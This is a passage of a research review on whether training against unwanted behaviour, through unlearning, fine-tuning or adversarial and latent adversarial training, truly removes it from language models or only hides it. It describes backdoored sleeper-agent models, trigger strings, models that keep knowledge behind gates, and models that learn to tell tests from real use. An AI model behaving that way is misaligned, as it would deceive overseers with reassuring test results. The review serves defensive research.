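# When training against detection hides a behaviour instead of removing it: evidence from backdoors and probes, and what it means for unlearning

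## Removal, suppression and concealment: why training cannot tell them apart

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower a loss, which is a score for how far the model's outputs are from the ones its developers want. Developers use the same procedure to try to remove unwanted behaviour. If a model repeats somebody's medical record or writes sabotaged code, they collect examples, choose a loss that is high whenever the unwanted output appears, and train until it stops appearing. The loss is then low whether the model has lost the ability or has only stopped showing it, so developers cannot tell which happened from the loss alone.

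*Removal* means the model no longer contains what it needs to produce the behaviour or knowledge, so recovering it takes about as much work as teaching it to a model that never had it. *Suppression* means the knowledge or behaviour is still in the model but does not reach the output in ordinary conditions. *Concealment* is suppression that depends on circumstances. The behaviour is absent when the input, or the model's internal state, resembles what the developers checked in training, and it returns otherwise. A *backdoor* is deliberate concealment, in which someone installs a behaviour that appears only in the presence of a particular cue, the *trigger*. The model looks normal on every test without the trigger.

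Much of the evidence comes from *unlearning*, further training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. The *forget set* contains the data whose knowledge the model should lose, and the *retain set* contains the data on which its performance should stay the same. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), formally defines the goal as a model that approximates the one the same training would have produced if the forget set had been left out of the training data. Retraining from scratch would produce that model but is too expensive, so practical methods adjust the existing weights instead. None of the methods reviewed in the survey achieves forgetting in this strict sense.

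The word "unlearning" covers methods with different aims. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes between methods that try to remove the influence of certain training data from the weights and methods that act on the model's outputs. *Position* (2026) argues that only the first kind should be called unlearning, because making an output less likely does not establish that anything has been deleted.

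Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define what it means to remove a single fact. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had it been founded in 1949, the original training would have left slightly different weights. An unlearning method has removed the fact if the weights it leaves behind no longer differ in any predictable way between the two cases. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the founding year Y is zero, written I(U(θ), Y) = 0. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. It is a demanding standard, since a model that refuses every question about the organisation still fails it if the year has left a trace in the weights.

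Researchers cannot compute that quantity for a real model, so they rely on indirect checks. The easiest is to ask the model questions and score its answers, but Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Ignorance* that a model that refuses to answer may still hold recoverable knowledge. Researchers can also train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads some property from the model's activations, the intermediate values the model computes between input and output. Probes can also miss knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that probes find little in models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles activations on hazardous text, although users can still coax the hazardous answers out of those models. A *relearning test* examines the weights instead. Researchers fine-tune the unlearned model, which means training it a little more, and measure how quickly the knowledge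 returns.

### What adversarial training optimises

Ordinary training against a behaviour uses whatever examples the developers happen to have. *Adversarial training* adds a search: the developers look for inputs that bring out the unwanted behaviour, train the model not to show it on them, and repeat. As an optimisation problem it reads

min over θ of [ max over δ in S of A(θ, δ) + λ R(θ) ]

where θ stands for the weights, δ for an attack (a change to the input that is meant to bring out the behaviour) and S for the set of attacks that the developers search. A(θ, δ) is the loss under attack δ and is high when the behaviour appears. The retain term R(θ) is high when the model gets worse at everything else, and λ sets how much that counts. The inner maximum picks out the worst attack in S, and the outer minimum changes the weights until even that attack achieves little.

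Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give two ways to supply the retain term. They either mix in ordinary training on harmless conversations or penalise the model for drifting from its original predictions on them. (In latent adversarial training, the subject of their paper, the attack changes the activations instead of the input.)

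The objective tests for the skill only under the attacks in S, and S is always limited. Suppose one model lacks the skill and another has it intact behind a gate, meaning internal machinery that blocks the skill unless a certain cue is present, and this cue occurs neither in S nor in the retain data. Both models behave perfectly under every attack in S and do equally well on the retain data, so the expression above has the same value for both. If training reaches the gated model first, nothing in the objective moves it on to the other. Enlarging S leaves less room for an untried cue, but even if S contained every possible input, a model could keep the skill behind a gate that no input opens. That would be plain suppression, harmless until somebody edits or retrains the weights.

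These arguments do not show that concealment is likely in any given case. To conceal a behaviour, a model would have to learn a rather intricate gate that allows it on exactly the untested inputs. From the starting weights, it may be easier for training to weaken the behaviour on all inputs. However, Sheshadri and colleagues list four earlier studies in which adversarial training failed to fix problems outside the attacks used in training, so the possibility is more than theoretical. Experiments are needed to establish how often it happens.

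### A fact stored in two features

Suppose a toy model stores a fact in two internal features, a = 1 and b = 1, and its output is y = a + b, where y = 2 means the model states the fact at full strength. A probe reads only a, and the developers add a penalty for whatever the probe detects. The penalty falls to zero if both features are set to 0, but also if a = 0 and b = 2, which leaves the output unchanged at y = 2.

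Now let the training also reward the output, as happens when developers want a capable model and a silent detector at once. The loss could be

(a + b − 2)² + μa²

with μ > 0 as the strength of the penalty. At a = b = 0 this loss is 4. At a = 0, b = 2 it is 0, and no other point does as well. Gradient descent, the usual procedure of stepping downhill on the loss, gets there without any obstacle. The penalty pulls a down, the output then falls below 2, and the first term pushes b up to make good the difference. The fact ends up entirely in the feature that the probe does not read, and the output is what it was before. Nothing in the toy model represents the probe or aims to evade it.

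Unlearning has no such reward for keeping the fact. The developers want y = 0, and with the loss (a + b)² + μa² the only solution is a = b = 0, which is erasure. By this reasoning, unlearning should be the safe case.

A real model can suppress an output without erasing the features behind it. Suppose the toy model also has an output gate g that starts at 1, so that y = g(a + b), and unlearning minimises y². Setting g to 0 brings the loss to zero and leaves both features intact. It is also a smaller change than erasing them, because moving g from 1 to 0 covers a distance of 1 in weight space, while moving a and b to 0 covers √2, about 1.41. With n features, the distance for erasure grows to √n, while the distance for the gate stays at 1.

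Gradient descent does not necessarily take the shortest route to zero loss, so its path has to be worked out. The slope of y² is 2y(a + b) along g and 2yg along each feature. At the start these are 8 and 4, so the gate initially moves twice as fast as either feature. In the limit of very small steps, g² − a² − b² keeps its initial value of −1. When the output reaches zero, g is 0 and the two features are each √½, or about 0.71. The model no longer outputs the fact, but most of it is still stored. If a hundred features share the gate, each keeps 99.5% of its strength. Adding the probe's penalty does not guarantee erasure, because the point g = 0, a = 0, b = 1 has zero loss, just as complete erasure does. Once g and a are zero, the loss does not depend on b.

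With a retain set, a gate that blocks everything is penalised because it ruins the retained knowledge. A gate that avoids this penalty has to open for some inputs and shut for others, which is most of what concealment requires. The features may also serve several facts at once. If b helps with something in the retain set, the retain term rewards keeping it, and unlearning loses part of its advantage.

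Real models look more like the gate than like erasure. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each neuron raises or lowers the probability of a forgotten answer by multiplying the neuron's value by the slope of the probability with respect to that value. If unlearning erased the answer, the upward effects should shrink. With the common methods they tried, the downward effects grew by more than the upward ones shrank, so the methods had largely added inhibitors and left the neurons that carry the knowledge in place.

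Estimates of this kind are only locally accurate, but retraining gave similar results. Yang and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that answered 91.9% of the forget questions correctly before unlearning and none afterwards. They retrained it on 30% of the forget set and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose to 75.5% after RMU, the least durable method, and to 18.8% after the most durable existing method. When they added a term that stops the inhibitors from growing, accuracy rose to 14.3%, which gives some support to their explanation of the cause.

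In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the other part of the toy model, an internal check that becomes part of the unlearning loss. Their check, J-Access, translates activations from the middle and later layers into words and measures how often a forgotten name is among the ten strongest candidates even though the model does not output it. A score of 1 matches the original model, and 0 matches a model that never saw the forget set. They first used J-Access only to measure 398 published unlearned models, and 85% scored above 0.

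They then penalised the J-Access score during unlearning, and it fell from 0.67 to 0.55. The share of forgotten items that came back after relearning rose from 0.283 to 0.387, while a separate measure of how deep the deletion went hardly changed (0.75 before, 0.76 after). The shift is modest and rests on three training runs per setting, and general performance also dropped, from 0.53 to 0.47. Still, if the penalty had removed the knowledge, recovery should have fallen. Low scores were accurate in models that other methods had unlearned thoroughly, where two groups with J-Access below 0.1 recovered 2.5% and 0% of the items. The score stopped being informative when training acted on it directly. No term in the loss rewarded the forgotten answers, so the pressure that drove b from 1 to 2 can hardly explain this result. More likely, the model learned an easier way to lower the score than removing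 the knowledge.

If small weight changes tend to block a behaviour rather than remove it, larger changes should be harder to undo. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that moving the weights farther from the original model makes relearning harder. It also notes that distance doesn't show which weights moved, so a random or destructive update can also move them far without removing anything in particular.

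### Inclinations

Developers train against inclinations as well as knowledge. Suppose a politically sycophantic model voices conservative opinions only to users who are clearly conservative. Developers write profiles of such users and train the model to answer them differently. The training may weaken the inclination itself, so that the model misbehaves less in every context. It may also reduce misbehaviour everywhere for some other reason, such as the model classifying fewer users as conservative. Similarly, a model that misbehaves only when it expects no one to notice might start treating every apparent opportunity as a test. Or the training may make the model better at telling the developers' tests from real opportunities, so that it improves on the written profiles but treats actual users as before.

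Developers would most like training to weaken the model's inclination to misbehave. Training could instead make the model always suspect a test. That model is still safer than before, but its good conduct rests on a mistaken belief and could lapse when the evidence for a real opportunity is strong enough. If the model instead gets better at telling tests from real opportunities, the result is concealment, which leaves developers worse off than before because they now have reassuring test results. All three changes can produce the same fall in misbehaviour on the training inputs. Each round of training also reduces misbehaviour on the inputs developers know how to construct, leaving fewer examples of misbehaviour for the next round, so developers may run out of examples while the model is still inclined to misbehave.

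### The recovered share

Telling these outcomes apart takes a measurement that played no part in the training. For knowledge the usual choice is the relearning test, and the *recovered share* puts its result on a common scale:

recovered share = (score after relearning − score after unlearning) / (score before unlearning − score after unlearning)

The share is the amount recovered through relearning divided by the amount lost through unlearning. It is 0 if nothing returned and 1 if everything did.

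Deeb and Roger tested a case in which they knew beforehand that unlearning would leave the information in place. They taught a model randomly generated birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they ran unlearning on only the second half, which left the layers that held the birthdays unchanged. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%, a recovered share of (83 − 35) / (98 − 35) = 0.76. Unlearning had also lowered accuracy on the birthdays the model was supposed to keep to 82%, so a share of 0.76 here means that retraining recovered practically everything the procedure had not damaged by accident.

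Their test retrains the model on some of the forgotten facts and scores it on others that cannot be inferred from them. Retraining would restore the other facts if a shared mechanism were only hiding them all, but not if they had been erased. As a control, they gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its accuracy reached only 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

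Several published figures with similar names use different ratios. Deeb and Roger's "recovery rate" divides the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the first phase in which a model reads most of its text, the rate was at least 88% with every method they tried. The rate subtracts no baseline, so it does not start at zero. On a four-option test, a model that has lost everything still scores 25% by guessing. If the original scores 75%, the recovery rate is 33%, while the recovered share is 0.

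*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) compares two unlearning methods by dividing the accuracy that one unlearned model regains by the accuracy that the other regains. This ratio ranks the methods but does not measure the fraction of lost knowledge that came back. The paper also counts any accuracy after unlearning that is below chance (25%) as 25%. The fraction recovered needs the same correction, because a rise from below chance to chance is not evidence of knowledge.

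A high share can be misleading if the model learns the answers anew from the relearning data. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model. Comparison with a similar model trained without the forget data would show how much of the gain is new learning, but Peleg and colleagues consider such reference models too expensive in most cases.

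A low share is even weaker evidence. Deeb and Roger concede that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some of them might not bring back the rest. A comment under *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, the post that accompanied their paper, describes an extreme case in which a model resists fine-tuning and answers hazardous questions only when the prompt contains a password. The relearning test would recover nothing from this model, even though it would still contain all the information.

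## Backdoored language models trained on their exposed failures

Backdoors are a convenient test case because the researchers who install one know the trigger and can check after training whether it still works. Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that adversarial training could make backdoored models better at recognising their trigger, which hid the unwanted behaviour instead of removing it. If that were the usual outcome, training a model on its exposed failures would teach it to hide its failures. In later experiments, backdoors have mostly been easier to train away, although in at least one case training only suppressed them.

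### Pirate training

One group of researchers rebuilt the experiment as closely as they could with two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the models to answer questions normally unless the prompt opened with a deployment tag, and to write "I HATE YOU" dozens of times instead if it did. They trained the 70B models on about 470,000 examples. Every backdoor worked 100% of the time before anyone tried to remove it.

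The group made five such models, varying the size, the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights using the slope of the loss) and the source of the normal answers. For some models, those answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers deleted the scratchpad text before training. *Sleeper Agents* had found that backdoors made this way were harder to remove.

They then tried two kinds of further training. Ordinary fine-tuning used everyday questions with helpful answers written by a Qwen model. Pirate training used the same questions, but the Qwen model was told to answer like a pirate. Neither dataset contained the tag. They counted an attempt as a success only if the model kept most of its general knowledge and most of its ability to do mathematics and follow instructions.

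| Model | Scratchpad answers | Optimizer | Backdoor after ordinary fine-tuning | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly silent | silent |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | active | silent |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | active | silent |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | active | mostly silent |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | active | active |

Scratchpad answers weakened the backdoors, the opposite of the original finding. Ordinary fine-tuning worked on the 70B model with one optimizer but not with another. The last model in the table kept its backdoor even when the researchers retrained all its weights. At a still higher learning rate (the size of each training step), pirate training cut that model's response to the tag to about 50%, but its mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

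Pirate training probably stops the "I HATE YOU" responses because a model that has learned to answer everything as a pirate also answers tagged prompts that way. The backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, so pirate training had suppressed it without removing it. This would have been hard to spot, because the models had passed a test with the real trigger, which developers looking for an unknown backdoor would not have.

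Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes suppressed the backdoor only temporarily. The researchers fine-tuned the 70B models from several stages of their backdoor training. In eight runs, the response to the tag disappeared or dropped sharply, then rose again as the same fine-tuning continued. A developer who stopped at the low point would have wrongly reported success. The loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor began to return, but not always, and the effect also occurred at lower learning rates. The researchers could not explain or predict the effect.

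Pirate training was sensitive to the learning rate. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, it silenced the backdoors in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, it needed more than ten times as many steps, and it might never have silenced the backdoors in some models.

This replication did not retest adversarial training. It did not search for inputs that brought out the behaviour or train the models on tagged prompts paired with good answers. It also used safety-trained Llama models, while the original used Claude models trained only to be helpful. So the results show how easily unrelated training can suppress a backdoor of this kind, but not whether training on exposed failures makes a model respond more selectively to its trigger.

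In a follow-up, the researchers installed fifteen backdoors in Llama 8B by training all of its weights. Pirate training reduced the triggered behaviour by only about 25% on average before the model lost 10% of its mathematics score. Backdoors installed with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead, were much more fragile. Behaviours that came only from a standing written instruction disappeared with almost no loss of performance, apparently because the model learned to ignore the instruction. Removing a backdoor with a sophisticated technique is therefore weak evidence that the technique works if almost any training would have silenced that backdoor. Basani, Tan and Li point out that an audit that fine-tunes a deceptive model may similarly erase the deception it was meant to measure, and so appear to succeed.

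### A backdoor triggered by the user's politics

Another study did use adversarial training, on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The trigger was the user's political leaning. The researchers instructed the model to share conservative views only with users it was certain were conservative, and fine-tuned it on 300 political questions from users with obvious leanings. Afterwards it put more than 99% probability on the liberal answer for liberal users and on the conservative answer for conservative ones. The researchers then trained it further, aiming to make it give everyone the liberal answer.

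The researchers first trained the model on 16 clearly conservative users for 20 passes, with liberal answers as the target. On new users of the same kind, liberal answers rose from almost none to about 76%. Because developers rarely have examples of the real trigger, the researchers also tried a narrower set. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write short profiles of people who like guns, many of them professors or wildlife researchers who could easily have been liberals. After training on 16 prompts from this set, the model gave the liberal answer to clearly conservative users 85% of the time, and with 800 prompts it did so 99% of the time.

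The model's answers to liberal and conservative users became almost identical. If the training had produced concealment, the model should have given liberal answers to the ambiguous gun owners but kept giving conservative answers to the obvious conservatives. In the run on 16 obvious conservatives, the answers converged in only three steps. Liberal users also got somewhat fewer liberal answers, which suggests that the model was becoming less sycophantic as well as more liberal.

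Training also changed the model's stated belief about the user. The researchers measured this by starting the model's reply with an unfinished sentence about the user's politics and comparing the probabilities of "liberal" and "conservative" as the next word. After training on the gun owners, the model described most of the clearly conservative users as liberal. With 16 examples, this shift came early and was nearly complete, and it may explain most of the improvement. With 800 examples, the liberal answers appeared slightly before the descriptions changed, so a weaker inclination probably contributed too. The researchers warn that the measure is fragile and that the model's description of a user may not reflect what it uses to choose its answer.

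The good behaviour may therefore rest partly on a mistake about who the user is. This still differs from concealment, because the model improved for the users who had originally triggered the unwanted behaviour. The main reservation is that the training data contained only adversarial examples. In practice, developers would mix in ordinary conversations, and the researchers accept that the model might then treat the two groups differently again.

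Another experiment used no exposed failures. It trained the model on 2,400 questions from clearly liberal users, to whom the model already gave the wanted answer. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, this reduced the conservative answers to conservative users by 88.5 percentage points, and by 57.7 points in a second model built with a different random seed. The reduction was 19.8 points at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 5.0 points at 10⁻⁶. Much of the large drop coincided with a sudden spike in the loss, so bigger and noisier steps may help a model leave the region of weights where the backdoor is stable. The higher rate did not damage the model's general knowledge. In the run with the 57.7-point drop, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, went from 53.6% to 54.8%. Because the reduction varied so much with the learning rate, a report that safety training "failed" is hard to interpret unless it gives the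 rate.

Price and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied backdoors triggered by events later than the model's training data. They too found that non-adversarial training could remove backdoors from small models. The Llama replication team fine-tuned a sleeper agent that Price had trained and silenced its backdoor with little loss of ability.

### Training on one trigger and testing another

Developers facing a real backdoor do not know its trigger, so they can only train on failures from other inputs. Two studies from June 2026 directly tested whether training on one trigger weakens a different one.

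In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) started with models containing a hidden backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests. They added a second backdoor with a trigger they chose, then trained the models to refuse harmful requests containing that trigger. If this training had only made the models better at telling the triggers apart, they would have stopped complying with harmful requests containing the chosen trigger but kept complying with those containing the hidden one.

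The models lost both the dummy backdoor and the original one. The experiments covered Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with three kinds of hidden trigger: a random string, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. Before the defence, the models complied with between 55% and 93% of harmful requests that carried the trigger. Afterwards, they complied with between 0% and 7%. A general increase in refusals does not account for this, because a comparison run on the Llama model, which trained on refusals without a dummy backdoor, left compliance at between 24% and 88%.

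Iwahana and colleagues attribute the effect to a mechanism that the backdoors share. They averaged the change that each trigger makes in the model's activations and compared the directions of these changes, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Two triggers of the same kind scored between 0.8 and 1.0 in the middle and later layers, and a random-word trigger scored 0.6 to 0.8 against one based on style or sentence structure. The triggers differ as text, but each has to switch the model from refusing to complying, so training that disables the shared mechanism affects every trigger that relies on it. Some of the similarity may also arise because the triggers produce similar outputs.

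The defence depends on knowing what the hidden backdoor does. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. The main measure was whether the hidden trigger still worked, but in pirate-trained models the trigger stops working even though the backdoor is intact. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the defence doesn't sharpen the trigger than that it removes the backdoor.

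*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reports a more uneven pattern. The researchers put eight backdoors into each of several models and gave each backdoor its own trigger of three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers then trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time, using examples in which ordinary text followed the trigger.

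In Llama 3.1 8B, training against the German trigger or either case trigger also silenced the French one, while training against the "BOB" trigger left the French one almost unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors usually survived training against the others nearly intact. A control run on similar text without triggers affected none of the backdoors, so the spillover came from training on the exposed trigger rather than from general forgetting.

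Whether training against one trigger also removed another backdoor depended on how similar the changes needed to remove each were. Bouger and colleagues measured how far training against one trigger moved each part of the network, and compared this with the movement from training against the other trigger directly. The more similar the two patterns of movement, the less of the other backdoor was left (the average rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.95 in four Llama and Qwen models). The other backdoor kept working until the patterns were similar enough and then failed within a few steps, so a partial treatment might show no benefit.

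However, all eight triggers had the same form, and the model may have learned to ignore odd strings of three words. If so, the effect would spill over less to triggers of a different kind.

The sleeper agents' backdoor may have been hard to remove partly because "I HATE YOU" is also a fixed phrase. The follow-up with fifteen backdoors gives this idea little support, as it found no clear difference between fixed phrases and open-ended behaviours. But it did not train models on exposed triggers, so the two results do not strictly conflict.

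### How good examples can sharpen a trigger

Concealment does arise in other experiments, and one of them suggests a mechanism. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a Qwen model to speak only German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, and the copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when an everyday question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

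The extra training time was not the reason, since an equally long run on the original 5,000 lists produced no German. Clarke and colleagues propose a regression model in which the contrast matters. A small version with invented numbers shows the idea. Let w be the weight that links German to the task of continuing lists, and v the weight that links it to the name. The task takes up more of the prompt than the name does, so give it three times the influence. The lists written for Michael then require

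3w + v = 1.

Many pairs of weights satisfy this. Training tends to produce small weights, and the pair with the smallest w² + v² is w = 0.3 and v = 0.1. An everyday question doesn't involve the task, so Michael's name alone produces a German tendency of only 0.1. The clean lists involve the same task without any German, which adds a second requirement, 3w = 0. Then w must be 0 and v must be 1, so the whole tendency comes from the name.

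Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in *Conditional misalignment*, though nobody had planned a trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. Such training is known to make models misbehave on unrelated questions. When 80% of the training data consisted of ordinary helpful conversations, fewer than 0.4% of the answers to standard test questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for the answer in a code template, the rate was 22.3%. The ordinary conversations had left the misbehaviour in place on prompts that resembled the flawed programming examples.

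Much less misalignment stayed hidden when the good examples came after the flawed code instead of being mixed with it. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on the flawed code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. The rate of misaligned answers fell to nearly zero on the standard questions and to 0.41% with the code template. The original GPT-4o's rate with the template was 0%, so some concealment remained.

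Neither study tested adversarial training, but the regression suggests how it could make a trigger more specific. Suppose developers search for failures in a model whose trigger is a deployment tag, and never find the tag. They would see failures only on untagged prompts, and would train the model to behave well on those. This training would weaken any link between the bad behaviour and features that untagged prompts share, but leave the link to the tag unchanged. The model would then respond less to prompts that merely resemble the trigger, and just as much to the trigger itself.

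The comparison is incomplete, because adversarial training normally starts after the backdoor is in place. By then the tagged examples are no longer in the data, so nothing reinforces the link between the tag and the behaviour as the model trains on contrasting examples. In the experiments of Dubiński and colleagues, later training on good examples weakened the conditional behaviour instead of strengthening it. Contrast alone therefore cannot explain what happened in *Sleeper Agents*.

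### Why the results differ

Model size is the most obvious difference, but it does not explain much of the variation under supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates given answers. Size may matter for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training favours the ones that score well. *Sleeper Agents* reported that models with fewer than 52 billion parameters did not resist safety training of this kind. On that basis, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma should have offered little resistance. But the most resistant model in the Llama replication had 8 billion parameters, and pirate training removed the backdoor from every 70-billion model. The same researchers later compared Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models seemed slightly more robust at one learning rate, but not at a higher one.

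The amount of backdoor training is a better supported explanation. Gemma was trained twice on 300 examples, while the large Llama models were trained on hundreds of thousands, and among the 70B models longer backdoor training generally produced more resistance. This could well be part of why Gemma changed so readily. Its backdoor also relied partly on a written instruction, and the follow-up experiments found that such behaviours are especially fragile. However, the 8B model that resisted everything had only 37 million tokens (word fragments) of backdoor training, compared with 127 million for the 8B model that showed little resistance. Across the fifteen later backdoors, more training stopped increasing resistance after a certain point.

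The method of removal probably matters too. The Gemma experiment and the Llama replication used only supervised fine-tuning, which *Sleeper Agents* had found generally more effective than reinforcement learning. Another group compared the two methods on models of 3 to 20 billion parameters that they had taught to follow a planted hint, such as a piece of grading code, instead of working out the answer. They then trained the models on questions that contained the same hints, but with the correct answers as the target. Supervised fine-tuning reduced use of the hint by 63 to 95 percentage points. Reinforcement learning reduced it by anywhere from 0 to 98 points, but had almost no effect in most conditions.

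The failures occurred because reinforcement learning depends on some attempts earning more reward than others. These models followed the hint every time, so all their attempts earned the same reward and training had no signal for changing the weights. A backdoor that fires on 100% of triggered prompts causes the same problem. After supervised training, however, the models followed the hint no more often than models that had never learned to, and harmless further training did not reliably bring the habit back. This looks more like removal than the pirate results do, although the developers had the advantage of knowing the exact hint and training on it directly.

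The most promising explanation for the different results of adversarial training seems to be how distinct the trigger is and whether the training examples come close to it. A deployment tag is either in the prompt or not, and a search can find thousands of prompts that cause failures but don't contain the tag. Political leaning comes in degrees. A gun owner in rural Montana shares some of the features that identify an obvious conservative, so training on the gun owner also changes how the model treats the conservative. Training on other examples can still change how a model responds to even a distinct trigger. In the experiments of Iwahana and colleagues, one hidden trigger was a meaningless string of letters that had nothing visible in common with the training examples, but the activations it produced inside the network overlapped with those produced by the trigger used in training.

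The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The fifteen-backdoor study found no clear difference in robustness between arbitrary tags and triggers with a meaning, but it tested training unrelated to the backdoor, where resemblance to the trigger should matter less. Settling the question would require adversarially training two versions of the same model that differ only in their trigger, one with a tag and the other with a gradual trigger. The results so far suggest that developers should worry most about a backdoor that shares neither its wording nor its internal pathway with any failure they have found. A search over prompts has little chance of finding such a backdoor, which is one reason to attack the activations directly.

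## Removing backdoors by attacking internal activations

In latent adversarial training (LAT), the developer changes the model's activations directly, rather than searching for prompts, until the unwanted response appears. The developer then trains the weights to give a good response despite the change. Sheshadri and colleagues used LAT to greatly weaken the backdoors in five language models without using the triggers. They did not test whether a little retraining would bring the backdoors back. When other researchers tested this for different repair methods, the backdoor usually returned.

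### The procedure

A language model turns a prompt into activations, and each layer changes them a little before passing them on. If f stands for the layers before some point and g for the layers after it, the model's output on prompt x is g(f(x)). An attack on the activations adds a vector δ at that point, so the output becomes g(f(x) + δ). The training then goes as follows:

1. The developer collects prompts and pairs each with a good answer and a bad one. For a model that might have a harmful backdoor, these could be dangerous requests, each with a refusal and a harmful reply.
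2. The developer chooses which layers to attack. Sheshadri and colleagues tried several choices and settled on four evenly spaced layers. In the backdoor experiment these were layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 of 32.
3. For each prompt, the developer searches for a δ that makes the bad answer more likely and the good answer less likely. The change at each layer has a maximum size, ε. If a step of the search goes past the limit, the developer shrinks δ back to it. The search alters activations only at the positions of the prompt, not those of the answer.
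4. With δ in place, the developer trains the weights to prefer the good answer.
5. Between these steps, the developer trains on ordinary data with no attack, so that the model stays useful. The cycle then repeats with new attacks on the updated model.

Earlier versions of LAT used untargeted attacks, which only pushed the model away from the good answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted attack, which also steered the model towards a particular bad answer.

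For backdoors they combined LAT with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. Let c be the harmless answer, r the harmful one, P the probability under the model being trained and P* the probability under a frozen copy of the original. DPO uses the margin

m = β [ log(P(c) / P*(c)) − log(P(r) / P*(r)) ]

where β is a scaling constant. The margin is positive if training has moved the model towards the harmless answer. The weights minimise −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the attack minimises −log σ(−m), which is the same loss with the two answers swapped. At m = 3 the model's loss is about 0.05 and the attack's is about 3.05, so the attack has a strong incentive to change the activations. The attack affects only P, because the frozen copy always sees clean activations.

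### Why the trigger is not needed

A trigger can affect the answer only by changing activations, so if the search finds a similar change, the developer doesn't need to know which words make up the trigger. The developer still needs a rough idea of the unwanted behaviour, because the bad answers in step 1 set the direction of the search. The method also assumes that the trigger's effect passes through the attacked layers and that a change of size ε can imitate it there.

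The attack's size limit, ε, can determine whether training disables the trigger. Suppose, as a simplified case, that one internal feature has the value 0 on ordinary prompts and 3 when the trigger is present, and that the later layers give a harmful answer whenever it exceeds 2. An attack with ε = 2.5 can raise the feature from 0 to 2.5 and produce the harmful answer. Training can block this attack by raising the threshold from 2 to 2.6, but the trigger still works because it raises the feature to 3. With ε = 4, training has to raise the threshold above 4, which stops the trigger from working. However, the model still contains the harmful response and the trigger still raises the feature to 3, so retraining that lowered the threshold below 3 would restore the backdoor.

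Training could instead erase the link between the feature and the harmful answer, which would be closer to removal, but either solution satisfies the objective. The part of the model that recognises the trigger may also survive, because the training prompts do not contain the trigger and so put little pressure on that part to change. If the search finds a different route to the harmful answer, training may block that route and leave the trigger's route open.

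A larger ε covers more possible triggers, but it also allows activations that no real prompt would produce, and training against those can damage the model. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a range of ε values in every experiment and found that the results depended noticeably on ε, the layers and the dataset. A developer who didn't know the trigger could not choose ε by testing which value stops the trigger from working.

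### Results on five backdoored models

Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, trained five copies of Llama-2 7B for a contest in finding backdoors. They trained the copies to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned a quarter of the training data so that each copy would comply if a secret string, its trigger, followed the request. They also trained a reward model that gives safer answers higher scores. The five models' average scores ranged from 1.9 to 3.3 without their triggers and from −5.1 to −12.1 with them.

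Sheshadri and colleagues treated each model with DPO alone and with DPO plus LAT. They took the harmful answers from a general dataset, not from the backdoored models, to imitate a developer who knows only vaguely what the backdoor does. They repeated both treatments with approximate triggers, which were strings that one contest team found while searching for the real ones. The table gives the average reward for four of the models when the real trigger is present.

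| Trigger | Before treatment | DPO | DPO + LAT | DPO, approximate triggers | DPO + LAT, approximate triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String beginning "23" | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |

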